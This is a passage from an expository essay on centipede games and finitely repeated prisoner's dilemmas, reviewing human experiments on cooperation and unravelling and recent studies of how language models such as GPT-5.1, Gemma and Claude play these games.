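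A first player facing someone who always passes would do best to pass at node 1 and stop at node 3, for a payoff of 4. A player who must pass with the same probability *p* at both nodes can't do this, because stopping more often at node 3 also means stopping more often at node 1. The average payoff is 2 + 2*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 1. The second player also does best by always passing, so passing to the end is an equilibrium under this restriction, and so is stopping at once.

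The same holds in the chess experiments' game. If both players always pass, the second player gets $64. If the second player instead passed with a 90 percent chance at each turn, they would sometimes get $128 at node 6, but they would also sometimes stop for $8 at node 2 or $32 at node 4, and their average would fall to about $60.70. A chess master can tell node 2 from node 6, so the restriction to one probability at every node poorly describes what such a player can do. It may fit someone who decides at the start to be a partner who passes and doesn't reconsider at every move.

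### Caring what the other player gets

Psychologists measure concern for others with a test of social value orientation. In the slider version, which Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011, a person makes six choices about how to divide money with a stranger. The score is an angle,

arctan((average given to the other − 50) ÷ (average kept − 50)).

Someone who maximises only their own payoff scores near 0°, and someone who weighs both payoffs equally scores around 45°. The test classes scores below about −12° as competitive, those from −12° to 22° as individualistic, those from 22° to 57° as cooperative, and higher scores as altruistic.

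Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, gave this test to people recruited online, who then played one of two six-node centipede games. The games' payoffs appear in a follow-up, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), which gives AI models these people's preference profiles. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. If both players pass throughout, they get nothing in the zero-end game (164 people) and split the final pot equally in the fair-end game (162 people).

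Because the pot grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling, passing becomes a worse gamble as the game goes on. To justify passing at node 1, a selfish player needs a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will pass next. The required chance rises to one in three at node 2 and more than one in two at node 4. At node 5, passing always earns less than stopping, because even half the final pot is less than the 150 points from stopping. In both games, backward induction leads to stopping at node 1.

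Most zero-end games ended at node 2 or 3, and the chance that a player would stop rose by about 12 percentage points per node. In the fair-end game, that chance stayed at about 20 percent throughout. Saponara and colleagues estimate that the fair ending raised the chance of both players passing to the end by 24 percentage points. Many people gave up money for an equal split, which a purely selfish player would not do, whatever they believed about the opponent.

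The link with individual scores was weaker. Games with no cooperative or altruistic player ended at node 2.92 on average, compared with 3.20 when there was one and 3.43 when there were two. Higher scores for either player were associated with later endings, with odds ratios of about 1.25 for the first player and 1.33 for the second. The difference between games with no such player and games with two is real but only about half a node, and some people who scored as individualists also passed in the fair-end game.

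The link may be weak partly because the test is too coarse for this purpose. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 5 cents makes the same six choices as someone who values it at 35 cents, and the test classes both as individualists. In the game used in the chess experiments, valuing the opponent's dollar at 29 cents is enough to justify passing at every node, so a chess player could score as an individualist and still care enough about the opponent to keep passing.

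Saponara and colleagues also fitted a model in which players give some weight to the other player's payoff. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 in the zero-end game and 0.4 in the fair-end game. Both groups came from the same online pool and should have had similar preferences, so the fair ending probably changed something else as well, such as what players expected of each other or how they thought the game should be played.

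Everyone played twice, with different partners, and the second round suggests that expectations mattered. In the fair-end game, the share of players who stopped at node 1 fell from 30 to 15 percent. People whose partner had ended the first game were much more likely to change their plan than people who had ended it themselves. Their concern for others is unlikely to have changed in a few minutes, but they had just learned something about how other people play.

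The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Their scores did not predict how they played, though people with higher scores had a slight tendency to reach later nodes. Careless thinking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the passing.

### Which explanation fits most people?

The usual centipede game separates these explanations poorly because an altruist, a level-1 first player and an incurable optimist all pass to the end when the pot grows quickly. Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed sixteen six-node games in which the models' predictions differ as much as possible. The pot grew in some games and stayed constant, shrank, or rose and fell in others. An altruist who wants the largest total should pass throughout when the pot grows but stop at once when it shrinks, whereas a level-k player's plan has to be worked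 out separately for each game.

Participants chose a plan for every game in advance and were told nothing about anyone else's choices until the end, so they could not learn from experience. The researchers then estimated what mixture of types best explained the sixteen plans each participant chose. One type's estimated share of the population could grow only if the others' shrank, so its model had to explain some participants' plans better than the other models did.

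In most of the games, only about 10 percent of people stopped at node 1. No single model explained the rest. Level-k explained a large share of them and quantal response another large share, while altruism, dislike of inequality and similar preferences explained very little. A model of altruists who always pass fit few people and also added little. The estimated mixture of models also predicted choices in games not used to fit it.

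This is the best evidence that most passing comes from mistakes and from beliefs about opponents. The same mixture may not describe chess players, who chose one move at a time. Standard theory treats planning moves in advance and choosing them one by one as the same game, but people may play them differently.

### Does choosing a plan in advance change play?

Hu and colleagues had the same people play six centipede games in three ways. In one, they moved in turn, as in the chess experiments. In another, they chose in advance the node where they would first stop, as Iriberri and colleagues' participants did. In the third, they specified a choice for each of their nodes, including those after the node where they planned to stop.

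The dynamic cognitive hierarchy model predicts that play depends on the format because a random player can behave differently across formats. In a six-node game, someone who picks one of four plans at random has a 1/4 chance of passing every time, while someone who chooses at random at each of three nodes has a 1/8 chance. More sophisticated players therefore have less reason to expect a run of passes when players move in turn, and should stop sooner. If players instead fill in a choice for every node, the chance is also 1/8, so they should play as they would when moving in turn.

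The results largely matched the model's predictions. People stopped later in all six games when they chose only a stopping point in advance, as predicted. In five of the six, specifying a choice for every node made no significant difference compared with moving in turn. The model alone did not correctly predict which games would show the larger effects, but a version that also allowed for quantal-response errors did.

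Earlier evidence was mixed on whether people stop sooner when they move in turn than when they plan their moves in advance. Hu and colleagues describe one experiment in which people stopped sooner when moving in turn in three of four games, and another in which people played the same game both ways in succession and showed no difference. Iriberri and colleagues report that their participants' plans resembled first-round play in other studies, but their method may have made people somewhat more willing to pass than in live play. The estimated shares of each type might therefore change if people moved in turn. The chess players in Spain and America all moved in turn, so this effect can't explain why the Americans passed so often.

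### Asking players what they believe

Players' choices often fit several explanations, so some researchers have asked players what they expect. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, recruited 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh for fifteen rounds of a three-node game. For half of them the total payoff grew from 30 to 70 points, and for the rest it stayed at 50. Wang set the payoffs so that in both games a selfish first player should pass at node 1 if the chance of a pass at node 2 was more than one in three.

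First players forecast whether their opponent would pass or stop. Second players estimated how likely the first player was to hold each plan and each forecast, and did so again if the first player passed. In both games, most players chose the plan that would earn them the most given their stated beliefs, but they did so less often when the pot grew (p = 0.02 for first players and 0.09 for second players). Wang suggests that some people like a larger total for its own sake and pass whatever they expect their opponent to do, which would favour an explanation based on preferences.

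The first players' result has a weakness because they said only which choice they thought was more likely. Someone who put the chance of a pass at 40 percent would be right both to forecast a stop and to pass, but Wang's measure would count them as acting against their beliefs. If more people held such beliefs when the pot grew, the difference between the games could appear even if nobody preferred a larger total. The second players gave full probabilities, so their result avoids this problem but is statistically weaker.

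Wang also found that after seeing a pass, second players were rarely certain that the first player was rational and expected them to be rational too. Binmore and other critics of backward induction had argued that a sensible player would react this way. Even before the first move, many players were not certain of each other's rationality.

Healy (2024) asked people about their preferences as well as their beliefs and reached a conclusion close to McKelvey and Palfrey's original one. In his centipede games, selfish players passed at early nodes because they correctly believed that altruistic opponents would pass back to them. This seems to contradict Iriberri and colleagues, who found almost no role for altruism. They point out that an earlier version of Healy's study used only games with a growing pot, where altruism matters most.

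That objection limits how far Healy's result extends to other centipede games, but the pot also grew rapidly in the chess experiments. At least seven of the 102 second players in America gave up $64 at node 6 for their opponent's benefit. That proportion is far higher than the 1 in 343 needed to make passing at node 1 sensible for a first player who cares only about money.

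## When does cooperation break down from the end?

The American chess players had little reason to stop early, because most of their opponents passed. In other experiments, people do have a reason to stop early, and they play enough games to notice it. Cooperation then tends to break down at the last move first and at earlier moves later, which game theorists call unravelling. This process takes dozens of games and often never reaches the first move, even though backward induction gets there in a few lines of argument.

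### Centipede games with less to gain

Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the centipede experiments and conclude that people cooperate often except under certain extreme conditions. The strongest influences they list include how much the pair gains from a pass, how much the passer risks, how many people play, whether they play repeatedly, and whether individuals or groups decide. They also think concern for others explains passing best, which conflicts with the estimates by Iriberri and colleagues. But most of the influences they list are features of the game, not of the players' character.

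Keeping the pot constant removes the joint gain from passing. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) did this in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, using payoffs that also made the equilibrium outcome the fair one, and people still often passed at node 1. Removing the joint gain is therefore not enough to make everyone stop immediately.

Krockow, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Competitive centipede games*, compared four versions that differed in how unequal the payoffs were and in whether players got anything if both passed throughout. People passed less when the payoffs were more unequal and when passing throughout left both players with nothing. In games with that zero ending, even an altruist should stop at the last node, since passing there helps nobody. A player reasoning backward from that node therefore has one less reason to doubt that the opponent will stop there.

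Rapoport, Stein and colleagues (2003), in *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game*, added a third player and compared high stakes with low ones. Their players did not simply follow the theory either. But a third player does make passing riskier, because someone who passes gets another turn only if both of the others pass. Suppose that each pass still doubles the pot, that whoever stops takes the same share, and that if either of the others stops, a player who passed gets half of what stopping would have paid. Passing then pays more on average only if each of the others passes more than about 26 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the two-player game.

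Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found a similar effect in games with no fixed end. Cooperation fell as they added players, even though they held the main payoffs constant. They attribute the fall to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

### Learning to defect first

The best evidence on unravelling comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Reinhard Selten, who developed the idea of subgame perfection, ran an early experiment on it with Rolf Stoecker. Each player earned 60 pfennigs per round if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50.

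A player earns more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does, so backward induction from the last round leads to defection in every round.

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions by intercom, and wrote down their reasons and what they expected the opponent to do. The experimenters had split them into groups of six, so each student kept meeting the same five opponents, but the students believed that they would never meet the same opponent twice.

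The students had to learn to cooperate before they could learn to stop. In the fifth game, only three of the eighteen pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then gave up cooperating for good after the first defection. In the thirteenth game sixteen pairs did so, and over the last five games 96 percent did. From the thirteenth game onward, the round in which students planned to defect first moved steadily earlier, from 9.2 on average to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth game. That is about one round for every seven games. (When an opponent defected first, the researchers had to take the student's plan from the written reasons or estimate it, so these averages are not pure observations of play.)

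The payoffs gave the students a reason to defect earlier. Suppose everyone plans to defect in round 10. A student who defects in round 9 earns 145 in that round instead of 60, and loses nothing in round 10 because both players would have defected anyway. The opponent loses 50 in round 9 and has a good reason to defect sooner next time. Once enough people defect in round 9, the best plan is to defect in round 8.

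Selten and Stoecker turned this into a learning rule with three probabilities:

- A player whose opponent defected sooner than the player had planned to moves the plan one round earlier with probability α.
- If both defected in the same round, the player moves one round earlier with probability β.
- A player who defected first moves one round later with probability γ, unless that round was already the last.

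Only 21 of the 585 reactions they observed went in a direction that the rule excludes.

Students learn more from cooperating too long than from defecting too early. A student who loses 50 pfennigs because the opponent defected first knows exactly what went wrong, but one who defects first in round 8 never finds out whether the opponent would have defected in round 9, in round 10 or not at all, and so can't tell how much more waiting would have earned.

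Experience also seems to have mattered more than talent. In one group of six, the average round in which players planned to defect fell from 7.8 to 5.5 between the thirteenth and the last game, while in another it fell only from 10.2 to 9.0. All the students came from the same courses, and the first group, where cooperation broke down earliest, included the one student who seemed not to understand the game until the twenty-first attempt. Groups this small could differ by luck, but each group could learn only from its own games, and a few early defectors could lead the rest to defect earlier too.

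Selten and Stoecker weren't sure whether cooperation would have disappeared completely with more games. They ran their rule on a very large imaginary population in which everyone started out cooperating to the end, and found a tipping point in α. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, nearly everyone settled on defecting in one of the last three rounds when α was 0.355, but in one of the first three when α was 0.356.

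In a small group, the rule eventually leads to complete defection, because the latest planned defection can move earlier but never later. Selten and Stoecker warn that this could take a very long time, and might never happen if people occasionally move in a direction the rule forbids.

### Temptation and risk

Repeats of this kind of experiment gave contradictory results. James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that, with practice, the first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 over twenty games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports a reanalysis of data from five earlier experiments, including that one, and a new experiment with students at New York University.

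Their explanation is that people learn two things at once. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold plan, which means cooperating until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. As the early switching dies out, cooperation in the first rounds goes up, even while the chosen round moves earlier. (A centipede game has no room for the switching, because the first stop ends it.)

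Both changes appear in one of their eight-round games. The share of play that fitted a threshold plan rose from 57 percent in the first game to 89 percent in the last. Overall cooperation rose from 48 percent in the first game to 61 percent in the eighth, then fell to 52 percent by the thirtieth. Among pairs who cooperated at all, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier every ten games.

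Embrey and colleagues varied the payoffs and the number of rounds separately. Two cooperators always earned 51 points each per round, and two defectors earned 39 each. In the "easy" game, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" game, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

To compare the versions, they considered only two plans, cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from the start. In the eight-round easy game, two cooperators earn 408 points each, while defecting from the start against a cooperator earns 336, so cooperation gains 72 points. Against someone who always defects, a cooperator loses 17 points in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperating is the better plan if the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 17/(17 + 72), or 19 percent. Worked out in the same way, the chance needed in each version is in the third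 column here:

| Payoffs | Rounds | Chance of a cooperator needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% |

In the last row, cooperating throughout with a cooperator earns 204 points, the same as defecting from the start, so even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate gains nothing by cooperating.

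Length seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, though researchers commonly believe that people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. The most important evidence is in the two middle rows. The eight-round difficult game needs twice as many steps of backward induction as the four-round easy game, but the same chance that the other player is a cooperator justifies cooperating in both. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. The greater value of cooperation in longer games could also partly explain why McKelvey and Palfrey's students stopped at node 1 less often in the six-node game than in the four-node one.

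Payoffs also affect how quickly cooperation breaks down. A player who expects the other to cooperate this round must choose between defecting now and waiting one more round. If the other also cooperates next round, waiting adds a round of joint cooperation, worth 12 points in both games. If the other defects next round, the player who waited loses the gain from defecting first, which was 12 points in the easy game and 36 in the difficult one. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other cooperates next round is above one half in the easy game and above three quarters in the difficult one. In general, that chance has to be above *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the gain from joint cooperation over joint defection.

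Cooperating in this round also carries some risk, because the other player may already be defecting. If so, the cooperator loses 17 points in the easy game and 34 in the difficult one.

By the same formula, Selten and Stoecker's students needed a 63 percent chance of further cooperation to justify waiting. A player in the six-node centipede game needs only 14 percent, so a player whose opponents have stopped early several times may still do better by passing. As the payoffs predict, cooperation broke down faster where the required chance was higher. It ended one round earlier for every seven games among Selten and Stoecker's students and for every ten in the eight-round easy game, while McKelvey and Palfrey's four-node centipede games ended one node earlier for every fifteen. I would not rely much on this comparison, because the three experiments measured different things over games of different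 lengths.

Embrey and colleagues have better evidence from simulations. They estimated how each participant learned from experience, then simulated how the people from the eight-round easy game would play with the difficult payoffs. Cooperation dropped below 10 percent in fewer than fifty games. The same learners had kept cooperating with the easy payoffs, so the faster breakdown came from the change in payoffs.

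### How far back does it go?

In the last fifteen games of Embrey and colleagues' experiment, only 3 or 4 percent of players cooperated in the final round of any version, but close to 90 percent still cooperated in the first round of the eight-round easy game. When Embrey and colleagues simulated a thousand games of that version, cooperation in round 4 fell to 20 percent, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

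A simulation that long relies heavily on the assumption that people keep learning as they did in the first thirty games. Embrey and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment in which Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play online for twenty weekdays, for up to 400 games of ten rounds each. The first defection moved earlier for a while, but cooperation had mostly levelled off by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the participants never defected first, even though this cost them a good deal of money.

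People like these give everyone else a reason to wait, as the altruists in McKelvey and Palfrey's model do, but it is hard to say how much they matter. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, unravelling did not speed up by much. In Mao's experiment, a large minority kept cooperating despite weeks of losses, a persistence that could not have been observed in a thirty-game session.

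Two more experiments reviewed by Embrey and colleagues help explain why other changes to the game can slow or prevent the breakdown. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea let players change their choice at any moment instead of once per round, and cooperation rose dramatically. Defecting first gains very little if the other player can retaliate almost immediately. Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman let people choose their partners, and cooperation increased with experience when players could see enough of each other's past behaviour. Cooperation still fell in the final rounds, but people learned that a good reputation was worth more than the gain from one early defection.

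For cooperation to break down from the end, players must also know which move is the last. Pedro Dal Bó found much more cooperation in the first round of games that ended at random than in fixed-length games that were as long on average. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2018) used random endings in centipede games to avoid the usual decline in cooperation near the end.

### Do better reasoners get there sooner?

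Some evidence suggests that groups end cooperation earlier than individuals do. In *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2002) compared games between two individuals with games between two groups of three, using growing and constant pots. The groups stopped significantly earlier in both experiments, though not as early as theory predicts.

Groups may stop earlier because only one member needs to see the backward argument and explain it to the others. But groups may also care less about the other side's money, or expect the other side to treat them worse. A later review of 25 years of research, which Kugler co-wrote, finds that groups come closer than individuals to the rational and selfish players that theorists assume. If groups are both more rational and more selfish, we can't tell from the earlier stops which difference is responsible.

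John Kagel and Peter McGee had teams of two play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and recorded each team's discussions. According to Embrey and colleagues, the teams defected earlier than individuals, and cooperation broke down faster but never disappeared. In the discussions, teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to do it one round sooner, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same thing.

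Stopping just before you expect your opponent to stop takes a single step of reasoning, which requires far less than common knowledge of rationality. Repeated over many games, it moves play toward the backward induction outcome without anyone reasoning back to the first round. The Spanish chess players' quick convergence over ten laboratory games could have happened this way. They may have been better than students at taking this step, but their opponents also kept stopping before they did.

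Certainty about what the opponent will do may matter more than strategic skill. *Social Centipedes* reports an experiment that divided people into groups and had them play a centipede game once. Players passed for longer with members of the other group than with members of their own. The proposed explanation is that when the pot grows as fast as it did in this game, a player should stop only if nearly certain that the partner will stop next, and people feel more certain about someone like themselves. This explanation fits the chess players in the Spanish laboratory but not the students, who stopped more often against chess players than against each other.

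Even a flawless reasoner can sometimes earn more by cooperating at first. Embrey and colleagues estimated which plan would have earned the most against the actual participants. In the first eight-round game with easy payoffs, the best plan was to cooperate until round 7 or 8 and then defect. By the end of the session, it was to defect from round 5 or 6. With the difficult payoffs, the best plan was to defect from round 1 in both the first game and the last.

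## How do AI models play games with a known last move?

The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment needed many games to learn when to stop cooperating. A large language model, an AI system trained to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, may not need any practice, because that text probably includes game theory textbooks with the solution. But the models that researchers have tested play very differently from one another. In centipede games, some stop at almost every node and one passes to the end. In repeated games, some keep cooperating in a round that the instructions identify as the last.

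### Eight models in the centipede game

Saponara and colleagues gave eight language models the same two six-node games they had given to people. The games differ only in the payoff if both players pass throughout, which is nothing in the zero-end game and 140 points each in the fair-end game. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

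The models did not play against anyone. For each of the six nodes, the researchers wrote a prompt, the text that a model responds to. It listed the payoffs, stated that both players had passed so far, and asked for one letter, X to stop or Y to pass. It did not name the game. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. This produced a plan for every node, including those that a player who stops at node 1 would never reach.

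GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped almost every time at most nodes, and GPT-5.4 always stopped from node 3 onward. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative. In the zero-end game, its chance of stopping rose sharply only in the second half. In the fair-end game, it passed at every node, including nodes 5 and 6, where passing always earns the player less than stopping. When the second player passes at node 6, they give up 40 points and the first player gains 80, a choice that no belief about the opponent can explain.

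In the fair-end game, two copies of GPT-5.1 would share 280 points, while a pair that stopped at node 1 would share 40. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 less than six months after GPT-5.1. Saponara and colleagues suggest that between the two releases OpenAI reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Most models played the two games similarly, whereas people had passed more readily in the fair-end game. Backward induction leads to a stop at node 1 in both games, but stopping in both doesn't necessarily show that a model had worked out the solution.

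### Stopping without understanding the payoffs

The models' results on the comprehension test that people took before playing cast doubt on that conclusion. Five of the eight models had a better than 97 percent chance of answering every question correctly. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23 percent chance, and two of these three were among the models that stopped most consistently.

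GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano nearly always failed the same question, which asked what the second player gets after passing at node 2 if the first player then stops at node 3. The answer is 30 points, half of what the second player would get by stopping at node 2. A player has to compare these payoffs to see why passing at node 2 is risky. A model that gets the answer wrong probably didn't use backward induction to decide to stop, even if its choices match the equilibrium.

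Gemma-4-31B passed the test and still stopped almost every time, so it is the model most likely to have understood the argument. But it would have made the same choices by always taking the larger share on offer.

The models also had no chance to work through the problem. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer, but Saponara and colleagues used only models in which they could turn this off. A Grandmaster at a tournament could think back from node 6 to node 1 before choosing, but a model that must reply with a single letter can't write down those steps, so its answer is closer to a quick guess.

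### Giving a model someone else's preferences

Saponara and colleagues then tested whether telling the models how much to care about the other player would change their play. The people in the earlier experiment had taken the slider test of social value orientation, and their answers formed 56 profiles. The researchers put each profile into the prompt, along with its score and a label for that type of person, and told the model to act accordingly. They weighted the results by how common each profile was among the people.

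The more a profile favoured the other player, the less likely the models were to stop. At node 3 of the fair-end game, the chance of stopping on the researchers' fitted curve was 78 percent for a purely selfish profile (0°) and 26 percent for one that weighs both players' points equally (45°). The only exception was the last node of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, so even a generous player has no reason to pass.

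So the same model, with the same ability to work out the game, may stop or pass depending on the preferences in its prompt. Some of this is probably just the model following instructions, since the prompt specified what type of person it should be. Even so, strategic ability alone did not determine how the models played.

The human profiles also made the models play more like people. The average gap between the models' stopping rates and people's fell from 46 to 28 percentage points in the fair-end game, and from 32 to 24 in the zero-end game. Even with these profiles, six of the eight models resembled the human players in the zero-end game less closely than someone tossing a coin at every node would.

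The models did not seem to have stable preferences of their own. Their scores on the slider test without a profile changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. These scores also had no detectable connection with how the models played the centipede games.

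### The last round of a repeated game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger set of tests, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Two of these are centipede games, with six and ten nodes, but the paper's tables do not show how each model played them. Affonso combines the centipede results with those from guessing games and a bidding game into a score for "strategic depth". A model scores higher by stopping at the equilibrium point. This is a questionable measure of depth, because a player who passes after correctly judging that the opponent will pass too may be the better strategist. The raw data are public, so other researchers could calculate each model's centipede results.

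The paper does give round-by-round results for ten-round cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. The prompts included the total number of rounds and the current round number. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Developer | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
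|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

A player needs only one step of reasoning to defect in round 10, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. The two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 seem to stop after that step. If they had reasoned backward to the first round, they would have defected in every round, as GPT-5 Nano nearly always did.

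Going no further can be the better plan. Affonso's nine frontier models, the more expensive and capable ones, played only against fixed computer strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the standard version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the possible plans include these:

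- Cooperating in every round earns 30 points.
- Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32, the most that any plan can earn.
- Defecting in every round earns 14.

Under backward induction, a player should always defect, but here that earns less than half as much as defecting only at the end. Constant defection earns 50 points against an opponent who always cooperates, so the best plan depends on the opponent, as it does in the centipede game.

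Claude Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in the last round probably understates its willingness to cooperate with a cooperative partner. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and less than 5 percent after its opponent defected, so many of its last-round defections were probably retaliation against strategies that had just defected.

Affonso suggests that models like this one treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he accepts that they might not be applying backward induction. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the model, just before its last move, which choice would earn it more points. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, ignorance of backward induction could not be the reason.

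### How reliable are these numbers?

Each frontier model played each game only once against each fixed strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of 72 games, so its true rate could plausibly be from 45 to 68 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of its 61 last rounds, and the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by chance.

Comparisons between frontier models and the sixteen others, mostly cheaper ones, are less reliable because the sixteen also played each other, and some of them hardly ever cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.6's had done so nearly three quarters of the time. A model that copies its opponent would cooperate less against Haiku's opponents than against Opus's. This probably explains part of the difference between Haiku's overall cooperation rate of 40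 percent and Opus's 72 percent.

Some of the paper's totals also conflict. It reports 51,906 trials overall but 54,560 for the sixteen cheaper models alone. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, so the larger figure may be the number Affonso planned. The paper also gives 7 to 20 game sequences per model for the round-by-round analysis, but its total of 7,668 sequences averages more than 300 per model. These discrepancies don't undermine the contrast between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper is a single-author preprint, and another team should check the results before anyone relies on the finer comparisons.

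Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models did not contribute less in the last round of a public goods game, even when the prompt identified it. Teo, an independent researcher, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, in a ten-round game. People's contributions usually decline over the rounds, but the models' stayed flat or rose. The models did cooperate more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Teo concludes that they respond to the general type of game without working back from its end. The paper is a working draft about one family of models, and Gemini 3 Pro's play shows that its conclusion does not apply to all models.

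### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models contribute less to public goods than models without reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single round in groups of four, with the common pot doubling before the group shared it. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 and its reasoning version in 2, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 99 to 93 with reasoning. Prompting GPT-4o to work through fifteen steps cut its rate to 33 percent. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a fifteen-round game in which models could also choose to join a group whose members reward and punish each other. Out of 20 tokens per round, the models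 without reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Groups did better when their members cooperated. In a ten-round version of Li and Shirado's game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 players.

These results fit the worry that better reasoning destroys cooperation, but they are not good evidence about backward induction. In Li and Shirado's single-round game, a player who contributes a point gets half a point back, whatever the others do. A reasoning model that aims to earn the most points will work out that it should contribute nothing, without having to reason back from a last round or predict anyone's choice. In their ten-round version, they deliberately did not say how many rounds there would be.

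Reasoning made much less difference to cooperation in Affonso's repeated games. He compared three pairs of models with and without it, and reasoning raised the strategic depth score in all three. Cooperation fell only from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the third pair, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its V3 model (36.6 percent against 31.0 percent), although R1 never contributed in 100 trials of Li and Shirado's single-round game. R1 may cooperate more when there are later rounds to gain from, but the two studies also used different prompts and opponents. A reasoning model can also miss the gains from cooperation in a repeated game, as o1's low earnings in Li and Shirado's ten-round game show.

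Reasoning seems to help models solve games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on games that a player can solve by repeatedly ruling out any choice that always gives a lower payoff than another. The three models without reasoning chose the equilibrium less often as the solution took more steps, while the reasoning model, GPT-OSS, stayed close to a perfect score. Players in these games move once, simultaneously, so the result doesn't show how GPT-OSS would play a centipede game. But given this result, a good reasoning model seems less likely to pass simply because it can't find the argument for stopping.

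A direct test would give reasoning models both a centipede game and a race game, as Levitt and colleagues did with chess players. There seem to be no published node-by-node centipede results for reasoning models, or for any model released in the second half of 2026.

### What can such tests show?

A language model that stops at node 1 may be recalling the solution rather than working it out during the game, as a person might. The centipede game and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks and papers. Researchers try to prevent recall with neutral labels such as X and Y, but a list of growing payoffs for two alternating players is easy to recognise.

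Changing the payoffs would be a better check. Suppose each player in the fair-end game got 200 points instead of 140 if both passed throughout. The second player would then prefer passing at node 6 to stopping for 180, and the same comparison would favour passing at every earlier node. A model that worked backwards would pass from the start, while one that had memorised the advice to stop at once would still stop. Saponara and colleagues' two games can't distinguish these models, because both games have the same equilibrium.

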